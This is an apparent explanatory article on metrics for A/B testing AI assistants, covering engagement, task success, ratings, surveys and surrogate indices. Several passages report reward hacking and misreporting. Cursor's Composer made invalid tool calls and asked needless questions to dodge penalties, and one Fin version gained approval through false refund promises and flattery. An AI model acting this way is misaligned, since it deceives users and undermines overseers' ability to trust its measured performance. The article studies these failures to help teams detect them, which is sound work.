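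The most serious objection to this metric is that return visits can reflect dependence. Someone who can no longer text their partner without asking the assistant to approve the message will return every day and look like a satisfied customer in the logs. OpenAI acknowledges in the same statement that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of emotional dependency. Return rates had also looked good for the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. To find out whether frequent users are better off, a team also needs evidence about how the assistant affects their lives.

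The argument for using return visits as the decision metric is strongest when users can easily leave. Egan and colleagues found that consumers see AI services as increasingly close substitutes, so someone who keeps using one assistant for spreadsheets after several months probably finds it useful. The argument is much weaker for a one-week test, or for a companion character that a user would miss.

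### Better models and heavier use at work

If activity depended closely on usefulness, use should grow most where models improve most. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), by Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar, examined this among business customers. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that between April 20 and November 22, 2026, total requests per active user grew 1.4-fold, and requests to the most capable reasoning models grew 3.5-fold.

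The researchers then compared 19 types of department, such as engineering and sales. For each, they looked at how much GPT-5.6 had improved on GDPval, a benchmark of self-contained professional tasks, and how quickly the share of requests going to the most capable models had grown. The correlation was 0.34, so differences in benchmark gains account for only about 12 percent of the variation in growth between departments. With so few departments, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.7, which is compatible with no relationship.

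OpenAI's researchers conclude that benchmarks may help forecast use but leave out much of what drives it. The result is also a reason not to measure a model's improvement by growth in its use. The study wasn't an A/B test, and departments may differ in training, company rules and how many hard problems they have.

The number of requests is also becoming a less reliable guide to how much work people get done. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports on the use of Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating coding and other work. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold from the start of 2026. If a programmer who used to send 40 messages a day now sends one in the morning and checks the result in the evening, a test that counts messages would record a 97.5 percent drop in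 engagement.

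## Task success as the decision metric

Task success means that users accomplished what they came to do, which is closer to OpenAI's stated aim for ChatGPT than return visits are. In principle, a team could measure it as the share of users' tasks that succeed. But few users say what their task is or whether they finished it, so analysts have to infer both from behavior.

### What the logs show

Each of the usual signs of success can improve when users are no better off.

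| Sign | Usual interpretation | What can improve it falsely |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer rephrased requests | The first answer was enough | People give up sooner, or believe a wrong answer |
| Fewer regenerated answers | People liked the first version | The button is harder to find |
| Leaving after an answer | The user had what they needed | Frustrated people leave too |
| Copying or keeping output | The output was worth using | People keep work they haven't checked |
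| Resolved support cases | The customer didn't need a person | Reaching a person becomes harder |
| Shorter time to success | The task took less effort | Hard tasks fail and drop out of the average |

Microsoft measures rephrasing by edit distance, the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one prompt into the next. Changing "hotels in Rome" to "cheap hotels in Rome" takes six insertions. A short distance suggests the user is asking for the same thing again, but a satisfied user who converts 20 euros to dollars and then 30 euros also changes the prompt very little. A user who starts over in completely different words after a failed answer has a large edit distance.

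Leaving is even harder to interpret. A user may close the app because they learned how long to boil an egg or because they decided the assistant can't help with their taxes. Regenerating an answer can also be ambiguous, since a user may ask for a second poem because they disliked the first or because they enjoyed it.

Time to success is averaged over completed tasks only, so a version can improve it by failing more of the slow tasks. Suppose users bring 60 easy tasks that take 2 minutes each and 40 hard ones that take 10. The current version completes all the easy tasks and 30 hard ones, for an average of 4.7 minutes per completed task. A candidate that completes all the easy tasks but only 10 hard ones averages 3.1 minutes, which looks a third faster. The share of all tasks completed within 10 minutes would fall from 90 percent to 70.

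### Why GitHub looked beyond acceptance

Coding assistants are the best-measured case because their output stays where the software can track it. GitHub Copilot's acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that programmers accept. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the original Copilot was optimized to maximize this rate, until the team realized that doing so could favor large numbers of short, simple suggestions. A closing bracket is easy to predict and easy to accept, while programmers have more reasons to reject a 12-line function, even though it would save them far more typing.

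Suppose two models each show 1,000 suggestions. The first model's suggestions are 10 characters long, and programmers accept 400 and keep them all, which leaves 4,000 characters of code. The second model's suggestions are 80 characters long. Programmers accept 300 and later delete a quarter of the text, which leaves 18,000 characters. The first model has the higher acceptance rate, 40 percent to 30 percent, even though programmers keep more code from the second.

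GitHub therefore began to optimize for accepted-and-retained characters as well, which count only the suggested text that programmers accept and keep. Its new model raised this measure by 20 percent and the acceptance rate by 12 percent. GitHub sells Copilot and gives no confidence intervals, so these figures are weaker evidence than a full report of the test would be.

Counting characters creates an incentive to write more of them. An early version of the model, trained by reinforcement learning (adjusting a model to earn higher rewards), produced overly long completions with too many comments, which are notes in code that don't affect what the program does. Programmers may leave a needless comment in place because it does no harm, and all its characters would then count as retained. The team added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

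### Higher acceptance from fewer suggestions

A model can also raise its acceptance rate by making no suggestion when its confidence is low. GitHub's *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* reports A/B test results for three releases of a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit. The last column below multiplies the change in suggestions shown by the change in acceptance rate to estimate the change in total accepted suggestions.

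| Release | Shown | Acceptance rate | Hidden by the user | Total accepted (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +29.7% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0.0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4.5% |

The April release had the smallest gain in acceptance rate but by far the largest gain in the number of accepted suggestions. After the May release, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw almost a fifth fewer, which was an improvement because developers had complained of too many interruptions. The November release had the best acceptance rate of the three, but programmers probably accepted slightly fewer suggestions in total. Whether the reduction in unwanted suggestions made up for that depends on how much they disrupt programmers, which the acceptance rate doesn't measure.

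The company behind Cursor, a competing code editor, put a price on unwanted suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward they used in training: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts,

expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

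The model therefore gains by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25 percent. The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions with a 28 percent higher acceptance rate, so the total number accepted rose by about 1 percent, and almost all of the benefit came from fewer interruptions.

### Lasting edits and the training of Composer

Cursor also has an agent that makes larger changes to a user's code on request. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe judging it by its "Keep Rate", the share of its changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. The rate falls when users correct the code by hand or ask the agent to try again. In one A/B test, a more expensive model for summarizing earlier parts of the conversation made a negligible difference to quality, so the team dropped it.

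Code can survive simply because the project was abandoned or the programmer never read what the agent wrote. And a rough prototype may be useful for showing someone what they want, even if it is then thrown away.

Cursor uses the Keep Rate together with a language model that reads the user's next message. Cursor treats moving on to another feature as a strong sign of success and pasting in an error report as a sign of failure.

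Cursor used similar signals to help train Composer, its own coding model. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company collects users' reactions to the current version, converts them into rewards, updates the model and checks it on fixed tests. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the measure of edits that persisted in the code rose 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell 3.13 percent, and latency fell 10.3 percent.

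These results favor the new version on every measure, but they come from the company that sells it, which did not report confidence intervals or the number of users. The shorter wait may explain some of the drop in complaints. The test also measured outcomes close to those Composer was trained on, a weakness it shares with Meta's test of heart emojis.

Composer, an agent that uses tools to read files and run commands, learned two ways to get higher rewards without doing better work. In one case, the team at first discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call, so those examples could never bring a negative reward. Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

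The other problem involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question. The team noticed through monitoring that Composer was editing less and changed the reward.

A decision metric can reward an assistant for attempting fewer tasks. Suppose the metric is the percentage of code edits that last. The current version edits code for 80 of 100 requests, and 60 of those edits last, which gives 75 percent. A version that edits less often does so for 50 of 100 requests, and 45 of those edits last, which gives 90 percent. Dividing by all 100 requests instead gives 60 percent for the current version and 45 percent for the other.

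Cursor's researchers argue that live users make such tricks harder to get away with, because people trying to finish a job are less forgiving than a simulated test. That argument is persuasive for failures that users notice quickly, but less so for code that works today and makes the project harder to maintain next year. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) cites an analysis of 567 sets of changes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, proposed to software projects. Maintainers accepted 83.8 percent, but the paper notes that this doesn't show whether quality declines as such changes accumulate over months.

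### Successful sessions at Microsoft Copilot

Microsoft's consumer assistant, also called Copilot, handles requests that don't produce code. Dastin's *How Microsoft's AI chief measures consumer inroads for Copilot* (2025) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said he focuses his team on the rate of successful sessions. An AI model analyzes anonymized logs to gauge users' sentiment and help determine the rate. Suleyman said the rate had risen dramatically in four months but declined to give the figure, so outsiders can't check the claim, which reflects well on his company's product.

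Sentiment could also have improved without any change in task success, because Microsoft had given Copilot a more amiable voice the previous autumn. The rate could also rise if Microsoft changed the judging model or its instructions. In an A/B test, the same model with the same instructions has to score both arms, with the arm labels hidden.

Microsoft researchers have published a method for building such a judge, called SPUR. A language model extracts signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction from conversations, summarizes them as a rubric, and uses the rubric to score new conversations. The researchers checked the scores against users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This shows that the method can predict those ratings, but not that it can tell whether an answer was right.

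A model's predictions can make a test more sensitive. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) describes a system that combines users' ratings of the coding agent OpenHands with predicted ratings for work they didn't rate. With data from more than 15,000 users, the confidence intervals were 40 percent narrower than in a standard A/B test, which would need nearly three times as many users to get about the same precision. The paper also reports that its results differed substantially from benchmark scores, so neither can safely replace the other.

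The mix of tasks can change as well. Microsoft's *Engagement, user expertise, and satisfaction*, a study of 45,000 Bing Chat users, found that heavy users did more complex, professional work than light users. If a better model leads people to bring harder problems, its success rate may fall. Analysts can compare success within each kind of task, provided they sort tasks by the user's first message, which the new version hasn't yet influenced.

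### Resolution rate in customer support

Companies that sell support chatbots have a financial reason to define success precisely. The company formerly called Intercom charged for each customer problem that its chatbot, Fin, resolved. Fin's *Reporting metrics & attributes* counts a resolution as confirmed if the customer responds positively to the last answer, for example with "that helped", and as assumed if the customer leaves without responding negatively or asking for a person.

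resolution rate = (confirmed + assumed resolutions) ÷ conversations in which Fin was involved

Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) reports an average resolution rate of 67 percent. We can't treat this as the share of problems solved, because nobody knows how many of the people who left without saying anything got what they needed.

An experiment showed that the resolution rate can rise without better answers. *Slower Feels Smarter?* (Tabacof, 2025) describes how the team added delays of 5 to 20 seconds to a random tenth of Fin's conversations. The resolution rate rose by up to 2 percentage points. Most of the increase came from assumed resolutions, which the team had expected to rise if more people gave up waiting. Confirmed resolutions also rose by about 0.4 points with the longer delays, and negative feedback didn't increase. Tabacof's best explanation is that a slower answer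 seems to have taken more effort. If so, a longer wait alone can make users more likely to say that an answer helped.

The company made Fin faster anyway. When a new version changes the response time, the team can add a third arm that gives the new version's answers at the old version's speed.

Asking a question can also change the count. If the customer never replies, the conversation is resolved if Fin gave an answer, but pending if Fin asked for more information. *Analyze conversational agents* describes a similar rule in Microsoft's tool for building company chatbots, where a session that times out can count as resolved if the chatbot has no unfinished plan waiting for the user. A candidate that guesses instead of asking could therefore score better on both systems.

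In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (2025), a customer who posts as bosbeest checked Fin's resolution labels by hand. The system had marked 16 of 40 conversations involving Fin as resolved, but the customer judged that Fin had not solved 9 of those. That would reduce the resolution rate from 40 percent to 17.5 percent (the post gives 12.5, which doesn't match its counts). One unhappy customer's sample is too small to estimate Fin's general error rate, but the company confirmed in its reply that it charges for a resolution when the user gets an answer and doesn't ask for more help, even if an employee later steps in.

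Fin now reports how often the same customer starts another conversation within 24, 48 or 72 hours of a resolution. A rise in this recontact rate would be a useful warning that a candidate is leaving customers' problems unsolved. But the rate misses customers who give up or phone instead, and it includes those who return with a new problem.

The denominator of a success rate matters as much as the definition of success. In 2026 Fin stopped counting conversations in which the chatbot was active but never had a chance to answer. If 20 of 100 conversations are of this kind and the chatbot resolves 48 of the other 80, the reported rate rises from 48 percent to 60 percent without any change in the service. Both arms of an A/B test must use the same definition. Dividing resolved conversations by all conversations would be a useful check.

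Large tests also make small gains statistically significant. *How We Built a World-Class Reranker for Fin* (Yarullin, 2025) reports a test on 1.5 million conversations of a new component that ranks help articles before Fin answers. The resolution rate rose significantly (p < 0.01), but the company withheld the size of the gain for competitive reasons. With equal arms and a resolution rate of around 60 to 70 percent, a gain of 0.2 percentage points would have been enough to reach that significance level. The company also trains its own models to learn from successful resolutions. This makes errors in the definition of a resolution more serious, because the models can learn to produce conversations that are wrongly counted as resolved.

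### Apparent success and real success

All these measurements can miss failures that the user doesn't notice. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract because they don't have time to read it can't tell that the summary omits a penalty clause. They thank the assistant, copy the summary and leave, so the logs record a success.

If s is the share of tasks that the assistant really completes and d is the share of failures that users detect, then

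apparent success = s + (1 − s)(1 − d)

Suppose the current version completes 80 percent of tasks and users detect three-quarters of its failures. Apparent success, which counts undetected failures as successes, is 85 percent. A candidate completes only 78 percent, but its failures are more convincing and users detect only half of them. Its apparent success is 89 percent, so it would win a test decided on that metric despite completing fewer tasks.

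A model can lower d by leaving something out. Suppose a user asks for a sales report based on 12 monthly spreadsheets, and one of them is missing. If the model mentions the gap, the user will probably send a follow-up request, which looks like a partial failure. The user may instead thank a model that bases the report on 11 months without mentioning the gap.

Fin's developers saw a similar conflict in an A/B test. On the podcast The Experimentation Edge, Tabacof described giving Fin more of the earlier conversation when it wrote an answer. Positive feedback rose sharply, but so did false statements, including baseless promises to process refunds. Customers who are told a refund is coming have good reason to press "that helped". A separate language model was checking answers for false statements, which led the team to reject this version. After the developers revised the instructions, false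 statements no longer increased, and roughly half of the gain in positive feedback remained. The rest had probably come from telling people what they wanted to hear.

The most direct remedy is to have experts check a random sample of tasks from each arm, including those that users seemed happy with. The experts need access to the source files as well as the conversation, or they will miss the same omissions the user missed. Detecting a fall in real success from 80 to 78 percent with 80 percent probability takes about 6,400 checked tasks per arm, which is more than 2,000 hours of work at ten minutes per task. Many teams can manage 400 tasks per arm, but a sample of that size can reliably detect only changes of about 8 points or more. Software tests take less work and can run on every coding task, though they catch only the faults someone thought to test for.

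### Conversations without a task to finish

Some conversations have no outcome that an expert could check. Microsoft has tried to make Copilot more of a companion and adviser (Nolan, *Microsoft wants its AI Copilot app to lure Gen Z from rivals*, 2025). Microsoft's *It's About Time* found that conversations about relationships and personal growth became more common around Valentine's Day. If someone asks whether to leave their partner, a good answer might end the conversation in two minutes or keep it going for an hour. The person may feel worse that evening and be glad of the advice a year later, but even then nobody knows how things would have gone without it.

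People who talk to an assistant for company may have no task. A judge that reads the logs for sentiment will still score these sessions, mostly on how pleasant the conversation was. A team can leave these conversations out of its success rate and examine them separately, as long as it writes the rule for sorting them before the test. Otherwise someone could reclassify a candidate's failures as casual chat.

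## Ratings, preferences and surveys as the decision metric

When a conversation has no outcome an expert could check, a company can still ask the user about it. The four usual ways of asking reach different people and measure different things.

| Method | Who answers | What they judge | When | Number for each version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Anyone who chooses to | Usually one answer | At once | Thumbs up ÷ all thumbs |
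| Side-by-side choice | Users to whom the app shows two answers | Which answer is better | Before the conversation goes on | Share of choices it wins |
| Session survey | Users whom the app asks and who don't dismiss the question | The whole session | During or just after it | Average score, or share choosing the top two of five options |
| Later survey | Users who reply to a follow-up | What came of the conversation | Days or weeks later | Share reporting a good result |

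### Thumbs up and down

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are most useful for finding faults. Google's *Feedback*, the policy for its developer tool AI Studio, says a rating comes with the prompt, the answer and the model's name, so engineers can see what the user was complaining about.

User ratings are much less useful for measuring average quality, because users decide whether to rate. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) mentions a deployed system where quality was 34 percent according to raw ratings and an estimated 83 percent after correction. People had mostly left ratings when something went wrong.

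If that bias were the same in both arms, the better version would still tend to get the better score. The comparison fails when the new version changes who rates. Suppose each arm has 10,000 users and 80 percent of them are satisfied, but unhappy users in the treatment arm are half as likely to press a rating button as those in the control arm, perhaps because the new version's apologies make them less inclined to complain.

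| | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Thumbs up | 160 (2% of satisfied users) | 160 (2%) |
| Unhappy users | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Thumbs down | 200 (10% of unhappy users) | 100 (5%) |
| Response rate | 3.6% | 2.6% |
| Share of ratings that are positive | 44.4% | 61.5% |

The positive share rises by 17 points although satisfaction hasn't changed, because the mix of users who rate differs between two otherwise similar arms. Yildiz, Safyan and Harper (2019), in *User Sentiment as a Success Metric*, simulated the same problem at Google with an optional survey. Response rates of 15 percent in one arm and 9 percent in the other produced a false gain of 7 points.

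### Sampling users at random

The main remedy is for the company to choose whom to ask, by having the app pick a random share of conversations in each arm. The app shows the same question in the same place and records every invitation and answer. Analysts then compare response rates between arms before they look at the scores. In the example, one arm had 360 ratings and the other had 260. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tests, so the team would know not to trust the 17 points.

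Equal response rates are reassuring but don't prove the scores are comparable. If the treatment arm had received 220 thumbs up and 140 thumbs down, it would have matched the control arm's 3.6 percent response rate and still had a positive share of 61 percent.

Inviting users at random also helps little if few of them respond. Suppose the app invites 1,000 users, 600 answer and 480 of those are satisfied. Satisfaction among all 1,000 must lie between 48 and 88 percent, depending on the 400 who didn't answer. If only 50 answer and 40 are satisfied, the range is 4 to 99 percent. A team may therefore learn more by paying or reminding a small sample to respond than by sending a survey to everyone.

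Statistical corrections are a weaker substitute. Yildiz and colleagues tried predicting the missing answers from what the company knew about each user. This removed almost all the bias on average, but the typical error in a single test of 10,000 users was still 6.1 points, compared with 7.1 without correction. When the company had only rough information about the relevant traits, the typical error grew to 10 points. One method of reweighting the answers did better, with a typical error of about 3 points in both cases.

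Morandi and Viswanathan start by reweighting ratings by topic:

estimated quality = sum over topics of (topic's share of conversations × positive share of its ratings)

This helps if people rate answers about code more often than answers about recipes, but not if unhappy users within a topic rate more often than happy ones. The full method therefore adds assumptions about that difference. On simulated feedback, its estimates were off from the true quality by 4 to 13 points, compared with 22 to 33 for versions without those assumptions. Even a 4-point error is larger than many effects an A/B test has to detect.

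### Side-by-side choices

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better, a feature that *Users as Annotators* (2025) calls comparison mode. If each version writes one of the answers, the share of comparisons that the candidate wins is its win rate, and 50 percent means a tie. This isn't an A/B test, though users often call it one, because each person sees both versions instead of being assigned to one. The win rate measures which answer people prefer on sight and can't show what using the new version for a week would be like.

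Asking people to compare two answers directly is more sensitive than asking them to rate each answer separately. A harsh critic is harsh on both answers, so differences between people mostly cancel out. *From Prompt to Product* (2025) compared tools that build apps from written requests and found that direct comparisons detected preferences better than separate ratings did.

The app has to randomize the order of the answers, since people may favor whichever comes first. *Copilot Arena* (2025) describes a code editor extension that shows programmers two suggestions in random order and counts the one they accept as the winner, without asking them which they prefer.

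An extra question in the middle of a task can produce careless answers. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, a user reports often skipping the comparison or picking at random when short of time. The writer of another post, *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, deletes the chat instead. Two complaints can't show how common this is, but random choices pull the result toward a tie:

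observed win rate = (1 − r) × true win rate + r × 50%

Here r is the share of people who choose at random. If careful readers prefer the candidate 60 percent of the time and r is 40 percent, the observed win rate is 56 percent. Hurried readers who choose by a visible feature, such as length, are a bigger problem because they can make the worse answer win.

A choice between two answers also leaves out the rest of the conversation. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government site for comparing models, where people can continue talking with both models before they vote and can react to individual messages. Votes and reactions can disagree, for example when every message is pleasant but the conversation makes no progress. Votes can miss effects on behavior too. In *Worth the Wait?* (2026), long waits made people less likely to keep asking questions but had no detectable net effect on their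 votes.

### Surveys after a session

Claude Code sometimes asks users, "How is Claude doing this session?" According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company records only the rating from this question, and it may separately ask permission to upload the transcript. This protects privacy, but it means Anthropic can't see what most of the ratings were about. Users can also turn the survey off or change how often it appears, so the people who see it aren't a purely random sample.

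Most chats have no clear end at which to survey the user. Some large social media and video platforms ask about the last session when the user begins the next one, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on the experience of staff from such platforms. This method misses users who never come back, probably including many of the least satisfied.

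The wording of a survey also affects how useful its ratings are. Participants in the workshop behind that paper found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is an easy standard to meet, so the question barely separates good from very good. YouTube has used a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", which leaves more room to distinguish between high ratings. For an assistant, the app should ask the question in fixed words. If the model asks it in the chat, a warmer model may get higher ratings because of how it asks.

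### Asking again after the advice has been followed

Users who rate an answer immediately are partly predicting how well it will work. Someone who has just received a plan for asking for a raise can judge whether it sounds convincing, but doesn't yet know whether it will work. An overconfident answer skews that prediction by making the user expect a better result.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested how much this matters by training two copies of a small language model as online shopping advisers. A larger model played the customer and judged the advice. It judged one copy's advice right after the conversation, and the other's only after learning whether the chosen product met the customer's needs.

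The researchers recruited 200 people and randomly assigned each to one of the two chatbot advisers. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products' hidden features only by asking their adviser. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

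| | Adviser trained on immediate judgments | Adviser trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility is −1 if the person buys a product that lacks the required feature and 0 if they buy nothing. Otherwise it is the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid.

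An A/B test that used immediate ratings as its decision metric would have found no clear winner. With about 100 people per adviser, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in immediate ratings runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.3 points, while the later ratings differ by more than a point. In one example, the adviser trained on immediate judgments falsely told the customer that two products had 8K resolution.

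The experiment shows that immediate ratings can hide a large difference in the quality of advice. It doesn't show how often this happens in real products. The purchases were hypothetical, and people learned the outcome within minutes from a source they had no reason to doubt. In ordinary life, whether someone gets a raise depends on the boss's mood and the company's budget as well as on the advice they followed.

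Data from a real assistant fits the same pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, value judgments or actions got more thumbs up than average. But ratings were far below average where users had acted on the assistant's words in ways that didn't reflect their own values, for example by sending an ex-partner a message it had drafted. The researchers often identified these cases by users' expressions of regret, so the low ratings partly reflect how the cases were selected.

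Ratings stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs with the assistant's encouragement, even though some had acted on those beliefs. Delaying the rating helps only if users discover the mistake in the meantime.

### Surveys days or weeks later

Survey results can depend on when people are asked. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) measured how likely people were to recommend the method they had used to set goals. Immediately afterwards, the chatbot's average score was 6.83, against 4.73 in the control group, a gap of 0.86 standard deviations. Two weeks later the chatbot still scored higher, but the gap was only 0.32 standard deviations. A company that relied on the first survey would have overestimated how much people valued the chatbot.

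In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,302 people in the UK to discuss either a personal problem or their hobbies with GPT-4o. Discussing a problem lowered well-being immediately afterwards relative to discussing hobbies, but the difference had gone two to three weeks later. The immediate survey therefore made the advice look worse than the later one did. About 76 percent of those who discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, but so did 60 percent of the hobby group. A team that asks users whether they followed advice therefore needs a control arm to interpret the answers.

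Some effects appear only over repeated conversations. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, some of whom used a flattering AI. Compared with users of a neutral AI, this group became more inclined to turn to the AI for advice relative to friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. A company might record this shift as loyalty. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends that researchers specify what would count as a harmful change.

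Luettgau and colleagues recruited participants through a research platform, and about 95 percent completed the follow-up. Ordinary users respond much less often. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) gives an average response rate of 0.75 percent for online surveys. At that rate, 100,000 invitations per arm would produce 750 responses. If 70 percent of respondents were satisfied, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more. A company could instead recruit a paid panel, randomly assign its members to the two versions, and ask them to report back.

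### When behavior and stated wishes disagree

Designers of recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos in a feed, have dealt with this problem for longer. They mostly infer what people want from what people click and watch, an approach known as revealed preference. Stated preference is what people say they want.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may want a refill or may hope the host takes it away. If the bowl held salad, the host could more safely assume that the guest wanted a refill.

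In their model, each person has an impulsive side that reacts to the current item and a thoughtful side that considers the whole visit. After each item, there is a chance q that the person still wants more. There is also a chance p that the item triggers an impulse to continue, whether or not they want to. A wanted item is worth v on average, and the time spent on any item would have been worth 1 elsewhere. In the basic version, this gives:

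items per visit = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

net value of a visit = (v − 1) ÷ (1 − q) − p ÷ (1 − p)

The last term counts the items that people view after they have stopped wanting more. The table uses v = 2.

| Version of the feed | q | p | Items per visit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 4 |
| Stays worthwhile for longer | 0.875 | 0.50 | 9 | 7 |
| Harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
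| Harder still | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | −4 |

Two of the changes raise engagement from 6 items to 9, but one makes people better off and the other worse off. An A/B test that counts items would score them the same. In the last row, a visit does more harm than good, so the thoughtful side chooses not to visit and engagement drops to zero. A company that kept making its feed harder to put down would see engagement rise steadily until people quit.

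An assistant usually takes more effort to use than a feed, because the user has to write the next message. Suggested replies that need only a tap make an assistant more like a feed. The model is also a reason to ask users whether they spent longer on the assistant than they wanted to, as well as whether they enjoyed using it.

### What carries over from feeds to assistants

Platforms have found random surveys about individual items useful. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook used predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to rank political posts, views of misinformation fell by 12 percent in a 15-day test. Several platforms also found that such predictions correlated with long-term retention, though no clear public evidence supports this.

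The predictions are a poor replacement for people's actual responses. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between the two. Prediction may be harder still for assistants, because thousands of people can rate the same video, while most of an assistant's answers have only one reader.

Stated preferences also need more care with an assistant. Viewers can often tell soon after a video whether it was worth watching, but someone who asks for tax advice may not know whether it was good until the following year. In the shopping experiment, the immediate ratings were misleading, even though they were stated preferences. The later ratings agreed with behavior, since buyers who had used the worse adviser returned more products. For advice, waiting until users know the result may matter more than whether the team surveys them or observes their behavior.

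Broad survey questions rarely produce a clear result. Platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that most ranking changes had too little effect on overall satisfaction to detect reliably. Effects on well-being were typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,400 answers per arm, and detecting one of 0.01 takes about 160,000.

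Narrower questions worked better. Platforms could reduce unwanted contact from strangers, for example, even when they couldn't measurably improve teenagers' general well-being. An assistant's developers could ask a random sample of users a week later whether they had found a mistake in an answer or regretted sending a message the assistant wrote.

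## Predicting long-term outcomes from a short test

A follow-up survey can measure outcomes a few weeks after a conversation, but some of those that matter most to a company, such as whether people still use the assistant in six months, take much longer to appear. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts agreed that companies can't run most tests long enough to see such outcomes. Tests typically last from three days to three months, and companies extrapolate from the results.

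Extrapolation is difficult partly because effects on retention build up slowly. On social media, a change in how posts are ranked can take about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily active users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, only about 15 percent of it appears within a one-week test.

### The surrogate index

Medical researchers often use a short-term measurement as a surrogate for a later outcome. For example, they may judge a cancer drug by tumor size because survival takes years to measure. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several surrogates into one prediction of the long-term outcome. The method needs data from the new test on each user's arm and early behavior, and past data on people's early behavior and long-term outcomes.

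index(s, x) = average long-term outcome, in the past data, of people with early measurements s and background x

estimated long-term effect = average index in the treatment arm − average index in the control arm

Background means anything known before the test, such as a user's country. In the simplest version, the analyst fits a linear regression to the past data. Suppose it gives:

predicted active days over six months = 10 + 12 × active days in week one + 8 × tasks completed in week one

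If a candidate raises active days in the first week by 0.10 per user but lowers completed tasks by 0.05, the estimated long-term effect is 12 × 0.10 − 8 × 0.05 = 0.8 extra active days per user. The team estimates the weights, 12 and 8, from past data, so it doesn't have to choose them by judgment.

The estimate is correct under three assumptions. First, only chance and known background determine who gets the candidate, which random assignment guarantees. Second, the version affects the long-term outcome only through the early measurements, so among people with identical early measurements and backgrounds, knowing which version someone got doesn't help predict their outcome. This is called surrogacy. Third, the same early behavior leads to the same average outcome in the new test as in the past data, which is called comparability.

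Even together, the two datasets can't reveal a violation, because the company never sees both the test arm and the long-term outcome for the same person. Sometimes a team does have both for some of its users. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) gives the example of a streaming service that tests the effect on 90-day retention and adds users over twelve weeks. After four months, the service knows the outcome for about a third of them and can fit the prediction to data from the test itself. If it has to decide earlier, it must use a prediction fitted to an older group and assume that people still behave the same way.

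Athey and colleagues tried the method on a California job-training program with nine years of results. They hid Riverside's long-term outcomes and learned the prediction from three other locations. An estimate using measurements from only the first six quarters came close to the program's actual long-term effect on employment, with standard errors 35 percent smaller than those from the full data. The index is more precise because it leaves out variation in the outcome that early measurements can't predict. But Sigerson and colleagues warn that the narrower confidence interval doesn't account for the possibility that the assumptions are false.

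### How a surrogate can rise while the outcome falls

Suppose half of an assistant's new users need it for work and the other half are only curious. A candidate version sends everyone a follow-up message the morning after their first conversation. Many of the curious users open it, but some of the work users eventually tire of such messages and leave.

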